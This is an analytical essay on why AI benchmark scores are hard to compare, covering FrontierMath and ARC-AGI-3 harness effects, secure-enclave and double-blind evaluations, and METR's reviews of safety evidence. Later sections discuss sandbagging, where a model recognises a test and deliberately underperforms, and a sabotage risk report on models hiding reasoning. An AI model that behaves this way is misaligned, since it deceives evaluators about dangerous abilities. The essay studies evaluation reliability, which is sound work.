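The difference in problems alone can't explain the gap. OpenAI's results may have come from an early version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the 290 included all 180, a model with those 45 correct answers would score 15.5% even if it failed every new problem. Epoch AI had moved ten problems to its public sample, and if o3 had solved all ten, the minimum would fall to 12%. For o3-mini, the same worst case gives about 17%, well above the 11% that Epoch AI measured.

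The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs puzzle tests for AI, tested o3 before and after its release and found good evidence that the checkpoint changed. In its ARC-AGI-1 test, a model has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the preview version 76% with limited computing and 88% with far more. The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model. It had less computing available, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products.

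However, little can be inferred about FrontierMath from the size of that drop. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but had not directly trained the released model on those puzzles. Practice on coloured-grid puzzles would hardly help with research mathematics. A different checkpoint is also a less likely explanation for o3-mini, because OpenAI published the 32% figure when it released that model.

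For o3-mini, the scaffold may matter more. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's claim that the model solved over 32% of problems on the first attempt "when prompted to use a Python tool". Epoch AI's scaffold also lets models run Python, but the two tools may differ a great deal. In Epoch AI's version, each piece of code must finish within 30 seconds, and variables don't carry over to the next piece. OpenAI has not described its version in similar detail.

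The best clue about o3 is the amount of computing used. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matches Epoch AI's. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that the higher figure came from settings that used a lot of computing per answer. If OpenAI obtained both figures with the same checkpoint, scaffold and problems, then computing accounts for most of the gap, and the other three causes mattered little or cancelled out. But OpenAI has not published exactly how the settings behind the two figures differed.

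Nobody has determined how much each cause contributed. OpenAI has not released the scaffold, the budget or the transcripts from its December test, and outsiders can't run the preview model. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general, and that scores might differ as a result. This explanation is believable, but it doesn't include figures for how much the changes affected the score.

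Similar gaps can occur on much simpler tests. Anthropic claimed 65% on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in the settings but couldn't establish which ones.

### Changing one factor at a time

Some later tests changed little besides the computing budget. When Epoch AI gave GPT-5 ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath, its score rose from 25% to 29%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the o3 preview's score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

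These gains are useful but small for the money. If o3 had gained four points on FrontierMath for every tenfold increase, as GPT-5 did, 172 times the computing would have added about nine points, which is less than the 15-point gap. This is only a rough guide, because a higher token limit helps a model only if it was reaching the old one. Epoch AI raised its limit in November 2025 because models were exceeding it increasingly often, so o3 might have gained less from a higher limit than GPT-5 did. But OpenAI may have used its computing for many parallel attempts at each problem, which can help even when no single attempt runs out of tokens.

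In another comparison, this time of two scaffolds, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath both in ChatGPT's web application and on Epoch AI's own scaffold, but it solved partly different problems in each. This evidence is too thin to establish that the scaffold affects which problems a model solves, or that it doesn't affect how many.

The tier had only 48 private problems, so each score represents about six correct answers. If GPT-5 Pro's scores varied between runs as much as ChatGPT agent's did on the easier tiers, two runs on the same scaffold would often differ by about five points. That variation could easily have hidden a real scaffold effect of the same size. Repeated runs with the same setup also solve different problems, as ChatGPT agent's 16 attempts did.

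### Two settings that tripled a score

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a grid. A model has to work out the rules and the goal of each game by exploring. For each level, the score compares the number of actions the model needs with the median for people who completed that level, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model solved 60% of the games. According to ARC Prize, people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

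In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which surprised the company because the model had done well at harder games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff examined the model's attempts and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the private reasoning Sol wrote before each action to work out what to do. On the next turn, Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again.

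The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost access to its earlier moves. OpenAI wrote a version that kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. With this version, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for each change.

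The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the new figure with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, then the official record. The two scores come from different harnesses and different games. OpenAI used the public games, whereas ARC Prize's official scores come from a "semi-private" set that it doesn't publish but has to send through the developers' servers. There is no reliable way to convert scores on one set into scores on the other. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private games, but on the official harness Sol scored 7.8% on those and 13.3% on the public ones.

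OpenAI adds that it had seen this problem before, on another public benchmark whose harness dropped the model's reasoning. It advises developers to use its newer Responses interface instead of the older Chat Completions. Epoch AI states, in a description of its benchmarks that covers FrontierMath, that it used Chat Completions for OpenAI's models. If o3 and o3-mini lost their reasoning every time they ran Python, Epoch AI's scores for them may have been too low. This is conjecture, and a model that runs code only a few times would lose much less than one that takes hundreds of actions in a game. Epoch AI could check it by rerunning the released o3 with its reasoning kept.

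### Astra on both harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes to itself, but it has to decide what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

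| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

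The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but effort hardly affects the comparison. At every level, Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter harness and cost less to run, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the advantage. ARC Prize reports single runs, which makes small differences unreliable, but gaps of 36 to 80 points are too large to plausibly be luck.

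On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain why. With private reasoning switched off, the model may do its thinking in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may think briefly in private and then lose the result. That would fit OpenAI's diagnosis of Sol, but confirming it would require repeated runs and reading the notes.

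The single runs also matter for the 99.9%, which is the best of six scores between 96.7% and 99.9%. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and the published version 99.99%. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that small adjustments are normal. The draft figure equals ARC Prize's result at max effort, and the published figure is close to its result at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched settings. The change is tiny, but it is a mild form of choosing the best run, and it turned a very high score into a nearly perfect one.

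### Which of the two scores to use

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every model gets the same interface. It also argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions while keeping its own notes. Another advantage is that outsiders can read the notes. With the Provider Adapter harness, even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries from one turn to the next.

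Testing every model through the same interface can still disadvantage some more than others. If one company trains its model to rely on private reasoning and another trains its model to write good notes, discarding the reasoning hurts the first model more. The Decoder reports a related dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded that general settings are fair if any customer can use them and the developer didn't build them for the benchmark. He ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He conceded that different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

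The case for the Provider Adapter score is that it is closer to what users get. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and it uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. A customer learns little about how Astra will perform in those products from a test without these features. The higher score is also more relevant to safety, because Astra's 17.5% at low effort badly understates what it can do with ordinary settings.

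Astra can score higher than it did with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize also tested it in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code, and it built search programs and maze solvers for individual games. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

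Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things, so comparing one with the other is misleading. The Next Web admits that it and many other outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain for two months.

ARC Prize's testing policy now commits it to reporting the two kinds of result separately and labeling the harness, but its summary table doesn't yet do this. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* gave one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model without naming the harness. It listed GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches only the Provider Adapter test, in the same column as GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, which came from the Standard harness. More recent entries include 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who plotted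 the column against time would mistake some of the effect of the harness change for progress in the models.

Even the Standard harness has changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored because that would have cost about $40,000. Its policy also caps the cost of each run at $10,000. All 12 Astra runs in the table above exceeded that cap, which was still in the policy in November. Letting Astra finish was probably more informative than stopping it, but ARC Prize should specify in the policy when exceptions apply, because scores are harder to compare when the cap is enforced for only some models.

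### How to judge whether two scores are comparable

The o3 and Astra cases suggest a procedure. It begins by checking whether the two tests match on seven points.

| What should match | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Questions and version | In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier and removed seven, so scores from before and after refer to different tests |
| Checkpoint | The o3 that OpenAI released was not the one it had demonstrated |
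| Tools | ARC Prize switches off code and web search unless it states otherwise; Epoch AI lets models run Python on FrontierMath |
| Budget | Epoch AI now allows a million tokens per FrontierMath problem, ten times its limit before November 2025 |
| Attempts and selection | The best of six effort levels has an advantage over a score from one level |
| Context management | GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action on one harness and kept it on another |
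| Grading rule | The treatment of missing answers can change a score by tens of points |

Missing answers are easy to overlook. At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have lowered the score to 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct, which made the 82% misleading. Epoch AI had a milder version of this problem when it tested xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked those as wrong.

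A mismatch doesn't always ruin a comparison. If the model with the higher score had fewer tools and a smaller budget, matching the conditions would probably only widen its lead. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed it to run that model on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort only. Astra had six chances at a good score on the Standard harness. But its 54.8% at high effort is still far above Opus 5's 30.2%, so the extra chances don't explain its lead. (High effort need not mean the same thing at two companies, which is a reason not to read much into the exact difference.)

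When the scaffolds differ and it is unclear which one gives higher scores, testers can run a third model, called a reference model, on both to see how much the scaffold changes its score.

1. Choose a public model of similar ability to the one in question, ideally from the same developer.
2. Run it on both scaffolds with the same questions, tools and budget, several times on each.
3. Compare the average scores, and also which questions it solved.
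4. If the averages are close, treat the original two scores as roughly comparable. If they are far apart, publish the original scores separately, each with its conditions and its cost.

Testing o1, an older model that was already public, could have narrowed down the causes of the o3 gap in December 2024. OpenAI could have run o1 on its internal scaffold with the same budget it gave o3, and Epoch AI could have run o1 on its own scaffold. A large gap between the two o1 scores would have pointed to the scaffold or the budget, since both sides would have used the same model. Readers would still have had to trust OpenAI's score unless it released the scaffold. If it didn't want to release it, it could have run o3 on Epoch AI's scaffold, whose code is public.

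Every report should include cost because it helps show how a scaffold raises the score. If a higher score also costs much more, the gain may come mostly from extra attempts or longer reasoning. Astra's higher scores cost less. ARC Prize had earlier said there were 55 semi-private games, so Astra's run at max effort cost about $475 per game on the Standard harness and $315 on the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

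### When the reference model's gap does not transfer

Using the reference model's gap to correct other models' scores, for instance by adding ten points to every score from the weaker scaffold, can give badly wrong results, as Sol and Astra show. Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI added retained reasoning and compaction. Suppose someone had used that gain to predict Astra's score with the same features, knowing only that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness at max effort.

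Sol gained 25 points, and adding them to Astra's score gives 88%. Sol's score also grew by a factor of 2.9, but multiplying Astra's score by 2.9 gives an impossible 181%. A third method uses odds, the ratio of the score to what is missing from 100%. Sol's odds rose about fourfold, from 0.15 to 0.62, and a fourfold rise in Astra's odds gives 87%. ARC Prize measured 98.6%, which is 1.4 points short of a perfect score, while the best of these predictions is 12 points short. Some of the error may come from the choice of games, since OpenAI tested Sol on the public set, but no simple correction would have worked well.

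The gap between the two scores differs from model to model for several reasons. A model that fails nearly everything may be too weak to benefit from a better scaffold, and one that is already near 100% has little room to improve. A larger budget doesn't help a model that never reaches the limit. A model can benefit from retained reasoning only if its reasoning is private, and it benefits more if its developer trained it with that reasoning retained. The gap can also vary for a single model, as Astra's ranged from 36 to 80 points depending on its reasoning effort.

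The gap can also vary from one question to the next. In one of ARC Prize's earlier tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one. On another game it scored 0% both ways. Its designers had built the harness around a few of the public games, a kind of tailoring that Chollet later ruled out. The harness's measured effect on a reference model would therefore depend on which game the model played.

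A reference model is therefore better for detecting a problem than for correcting one. A large gap is a clear warning that the scaffold matters, but a small gap is only mildly reassuring because the new model may be able to use a feature that the older one could not. Using two or three reference models of different ability helps. If the gap grows with ability, it would probably be larger for a stronger model, at least until scores approach 100%.

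If the scores can't be made comparable, it is better to publish both than to combine them, and to disclose any change to either. OpenAI's launch page for Astra did neither consistently. Fortune compared saved copies of the page and found that the FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was 87.8% in the first copy, 78% about three hours later and 83% the next day. According to The Next Web, OpenAI attributes differences of a few points to the checkpoint, the scaffold and chance, but a fall of nearly ten points in about three hours needs a more specific explanation. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI proposed requiring companies to state what changed whenever they revise a published score.

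## Running a test without seeing the model: Google's AI co-mathematician and secure enclaves

Epoch AI could test o3 independently only because OpenAI had released it. In May 2026, Google let Epoch AI test a system that was not generally available. Epoch AI typed FrontierMath problems into Google's interface and collected the answers, and the developers agreed not to look at the problems or the system's work on them. This arrangement settles several questions that remain open when a developer supplies the outputs, but it depends on Google keeping its promise. Engineers are now trying to replace that promise with hardware that prevents either side from seeing the other's secrets.

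### Epoch AI enters the problems itself

The AI co-mathematician is a workbench for research mathematicians. A coordinating agent discusses the problem with the user and divides the work among other agents, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Many of these agents run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. The system normally asks its user for help when it gets stuck, so Google built a special mode for benchmarks. In this mode, according to *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026), the system skips the opening conversation, works only on solving the problem and must answer within 48 hours.

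Epoch AI used the 48 private problems of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The co-mathematician solved 23 of them (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved nine (19%) on Epoch AI's standard harness. The co-mathematician solved three problems that no earlier system had solved and failed on two that others had solved, which implies that all the earlier systems together had solved 22. The co-mathematician's score is for the version of Tier 4 that Epoch AI replaced in June 2026.

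A gap of 14 problems is too large to attribute to luck. Zheng and colleagues credit it to the system's parallel lines of investigation, cycles of review and tools, but the comparison can't establish that, because the budgets and tools also differed. The co-mathematician didn't have the million-token limit of Epoch AI's harness, and it could search the literature and use Gemini Deep Think, which uses more computing on each answer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it probably cost more to run than the systems Epoch AI had tested before. Measuring how much the system's design contributed would require running Gemini 3.1 Pro on a simpler scaffold with a similar budget and tools.

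### What still rested on Google's word

The table compares this test with OpenAI's run of ChatGPT agent on FrontierMath.

| Premise | ChatGPT agent: OpenAI supplied the answers | AI co-mathematician: Epoch AI used the interface |
|---|---|---|
| The named model produced the answers | OpenAI's word | Google's word |
| Nobody helped it | OpenAI's word | Epoch AI gave no help; Google's staff could have helped only by breaking the agreement |
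| Every attempt counts | OpenAI's word that it made 16 attempts per problem | Epoch AI entered the problems, so it knows how many attempts there were |
| The model had not met the questions | OpenAI had most of the solutions | Google had no solutions, but earlier tests had sent it the problem statements |
| The stated conditions are accurate | OpenAI's word | Epoch AI could time the answers; the amount of computing is Google's word |

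The clearest improvement is that Epoch AI could count Google's attempts. It saw every answer as it arrived, so Google could not make many runs and hand over only the best.

Human help is harder to rule out. The co-mathematician had up to two days for each problem, long enough for a specialist to contribute, so Google's promise that nobody watched matters more than it would with a chatbot that answers in seconds. The promise is believable because secretly helping with dozens of research-level problems would have required specialists in many fields.

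Readers know much less about the computing the system used. Zheng and colleagues say only that each attempt used roughly as many model and tool calls as a long session of AI-assisted programming. Epoch AI could not check which models were running behind the interface, or whether the system had more resources than Google gives the mathematicians in its limited release.

The promise also has to hold after the test ends. The co-mathematician is designed to keep a lasting record of its work, including failed attempts. After the test, its workspaces would have held the problem statements and long attempts at solving them, including 23 that reached the right answer. Training a model on this material would damage the benchmark more than training it on the statements alone. Zheng and colleagues write that the developers did not observe the workspaces during the evaluation, but they don't say what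 happened to them afterwards.

The description of the blind procedure also comes from Google. Zheng and colleagues thank Greg Burnham of Epoch AI for coordinating the evaluation. However, Epoch AI's page on the old Tier 4 has notes on unusual runs of several other models but none on this run.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define a mutual privacy problem as one in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need to know exactly which version of the model is answering, while the owner's machines must receive the evaluator's secret questions in order to answer them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements concentrate on protecting the developer and rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

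### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its working memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The processor can also prove to outsiders which software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that it does this by signing statements with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that anyone can use to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

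The statement the chip signs is called an attestation. It contains hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing a file even slightly changes its hash. A test in an enclave could then run as follows.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree which program will run and what it will release. One of them rents the enclave and starts it.
2. The chip takes the hash of each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the test program, and signs the list.
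3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Each also sends the chip a random number to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
4. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the evaluator uploads the encrypted questions. The program takes the hash of the weights, which identifies the checkpoint without revealing it.
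5. Once both parties have approved the code, the model answers the questions.
6. The program releases only the agreed result. When the enclave shuts down, the chip destroys the key to its memory.

The hashes in the attestation are useful only if the parties know which software they identify. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to be open source and the builds to be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source code gets the same file and the same hash. The lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

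Both parties may also have trade secrets in their code. A developer doesn't want to show outsiders how it runs its model, but an evaluator can't approve hidden code that might copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues point out that even secret code is built from elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that aren't secret. The developer can therefore hide parts of its code while the enclave checks that those parts call only operations on an approved list. If no operation on the list can send data out of the enclave, the hidden code can't leak the questions.

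An enclave changes who has to be trusted. To read the secrets, the cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer or find a flaw in the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing future chips in enclosures that erase their keys if anyone tampers with them, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. A benchmark's owner needs much less protection if the main fear is that a developer will train on the questions by accident.

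### The double-blind pilot

Google announced a double-blind AI evaluation on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that handles the uploads and approvals. The two outside evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

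The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. The prompts tried to elicit harmful answers on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to their prompts.

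This was a large step from the previous trial. In 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI had tested the same idea on GPT-2, an old public model, with five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

Trask and colleagues report in their technical account that the pilot left out some of the safeguards in the design. Google's model depends on proprietary code, and rewriting that code with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Part of it therefore ran without anyone outside Google inspecting it or checking it against the approved list. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. The enclave's operating system was open source, but outsiders could not reproduce its builds, which require private signing keys. The parties also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

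These gaps matter because the usual argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud company has little reason to work against its customer. In this pilot the cloud company was Google, from which AVERI and Singapore's institute were trying to hide their prompts. Google also wrote the uninspected code that handled those prompts in readable form. There is no sign that Google misused this position, but the evaluators had to trust it more than Isaac and colleagues suggest in their announcement. Renting the enclave from another cloud company would help, although Google would then have to trust its weights to that company's machines.

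The pilot also provided less evidence of the model's identity than it could have. Trask and colleagues describe how the enclave fingerprints its software, but they don't mention a published fingerprint of Gemini's weights. They don't report any scores either, so readers can't compare the results with those of an ordinary test. The pilot did show that two organisations could bring real secrets to the same machine, which was its purpose.

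Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. The extra computing seems to be a smaller obstacle. They put it at less than 5%, a figure taken from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than from the pilot. Model size is another difficulty, because Flash-Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the data that passes between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) finds that, with changes to software and configuration, models run almost as fast with this protection as without it.

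### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone verify a score without trusting a chip. It shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to benchmarks. The developer runs its model on a dataset and produces a proof for the outputs. Anyone can then check that a model with certain fixed weights achieved the stated score, without seeing the weights. If the developer used different weights for some of the questions, the proof would fail.

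The proof is difficult to produce because it has to account for every arithmetic step the model takes, which requires far more computing than the run itself. South and colleagues demonstrate their method on a sample of real models and report that the computing requirements vary by model. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, an enclave is probably the more practical choice for now.

South and colleagues' method also works with public questions, but the proof would be just as valid if the developer had trained on those questions, or had tested many versions and published a proof only for the best. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one leading company tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. The double-blind pilot avoided both problems. With PySyft, code runs only after both parties approve it, so an evaluator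 with secret questions knows how often a developer has taken the test.

### Checking which model an interface serves

An evaluator who has only an interface can still use statistical tests to look for evidence about the model behind it. Researchers developed these tests mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies offer as a paid service. A company can save money by serving a substitute, often a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely.

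Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets could come from the same source. Their test relies on a measure of how similar two answers are. One simple measure counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The test statistic is

(average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

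If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and the statistic is close to zero. If answers instead agree at an average of 60 positions within each set but only 50 between the sets, the statistic is 60 + 60 − 2 × 50 = 20. To find out whether chance could produce a value that high, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the statistic each time.

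With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across various alterations. In a typical case, it would therefore miss the alteration more than a fifth of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried the test on 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from 11 of the services differed from those of the original weights.

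Later work found the test less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is no better than guessing for a test with a 5% false alarm rate. Detection also fell to about 5% when the service used a substitute for only a fifth of its answers. The test can also raise false alarms, because two companies can run identical weights with different software and get different answers.

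Newer methods are designed to fix these weaknesses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) sends each prompt to the service only once and uses prompts that look like those of ordinary users, so the service can't easily detect an audit and give better answers during it. The tester generates several answers to the same prompt with the trusted copy and ranks the service's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead calculates how probable each of the service's answers would be under the claimed model and counts the very improbable ones, allowing for legitimate differences in settings and software. It also cites research showing that a service can fake the fingerprints that some other methods rely on.

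All of these tests need something to compare the service with, and outsiders have no trusted copy of an unreleased proprietary model, but Gao and colleagues' test needs only samples of its answers. An evaluator could collect several answers to each of a few hundred harmless prompts during a pre-release test, then send the same prompts to the public version later. If the answers clearly differed, the developer would at least have to explain what had changed. AVERI could have made a similar comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without waiting, since that model was already public.

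### Good elicitation and the deployed model

Scher and Thiergart distinguish three difficulties in verifying an evaluation: testing the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation effective. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs address the first two. Google's co-mathematician shows how much the third can matter. Zheng and colleagues say the system uses standard Gemini models without special training. An enclave that fingerprinted Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore have produced the same fingerprint whether the model was running on Epoch AI's harness, where it solved nine problems, or as part of the co-mathematician, which solved 23.

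An attestation, like an MLPerf audit, could therefore confirm a misleadingly low score in a test for dangerous abilities. The cause might be a weak scaffold or the model itself, which may have been trained to underperform. Petrie and colleagues describe making tests robust to such models as a very difficult open problem. They think hardware could in principle verify that no such training took place, but that this would be hard while keeping the training private.

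The tested weights may also differ from the ones that customers use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has an incentive to swap versions if the one that does best in an audit is not the one that sells best. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about the model but would let outsiders see whether two tests used the same version. Someone still has to check that the identifier matches the version being run. Scher and Thiergart propose confirming that the same code and weights run in deployment as in the evaluation, which would mean running the public service in enclaves too.

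Even then, a changed fingerprint would be hard to interpret. Developers update their models after release, and any change to the weights, however small, produces a completely different hash. The evaluator couldn't tell from the hash whether the developer had made a minor correction or substituted a new model, so they would have to test the updated version again.

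## METR's reviews: judging a company's safety evidence from its own records

An enclave can prove which model took a test, but not that the test brought out everything the model can do. This limitation matters most in safety evaluations, where the developer usually hopes to report that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Since 2025 the non-profit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk, working mainly from documents, data and answers that Anthropic supplied. METR has mostly agreed with the conclusions but has been less satisfied with the evidence.

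### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A single genuine success is enough to establish that a model can write a working cyberattack. To establish that it can't, testers would have to rule out every better prompt, tool and budget. Repeated failures could also be due to chance. A model that succeeds in 3% of attempts will fail every time in about one of every 20 tests of 100 attempts, because 0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05.

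Each of the five premises behind a claim about a model has a counterpart that can make a score too low.

| Premise | What makes a high score misleading | What makes a low score misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The named model produced the answers | A stronger checkpoint took the test | A weaker checkpoint took it, or one whose safeguards made it refuse |
| Nobody helped it | Staff gave hints | The model worked alone, while a real attacker would correct its mistakes |
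| Every attempt counts | The developer reports only the best runs | The developer leaves out the successes, or reports an average when one success could do the harm |
| The model had not met the questions | It remembered the solutions | It recognised the test and held back |
| The stated conditions are accurate | The budget was larger than stated | The conditions are accurate but too weak to bring out the ability |

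Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model. A grader who has only the model's answers can score them all accurately and still not know whether the model was sandbagging.

Developers therefore support a low score by arguing that it is believable, and outsiders grade the argument. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a holistic review. Reviewers look for gaps in the reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence for a problem as evidence that there is no problem, or ignoring inconvenient results. They can't find faults that only appear in testing, and the documents they read describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how the safeguards work in practice.

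A developer can sometimes run a much stronger test than any outsider could. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company tried to measure the worst that its gpt-oss models could do. Because anyone can download and retrain these models, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as possible. It then gave its methods and test records to outside reviewers, including METR. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to their advice and published its reasons for rejecting some of it. Reviewing OpenAI's evidence was probably a better use of the reviewers' time than running a weaker test of their own, but they had to trust that OpenAI had tried hard to make the models dangerous.

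### What METR checked in 2025

In the *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help to bring about a later catastrophe. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

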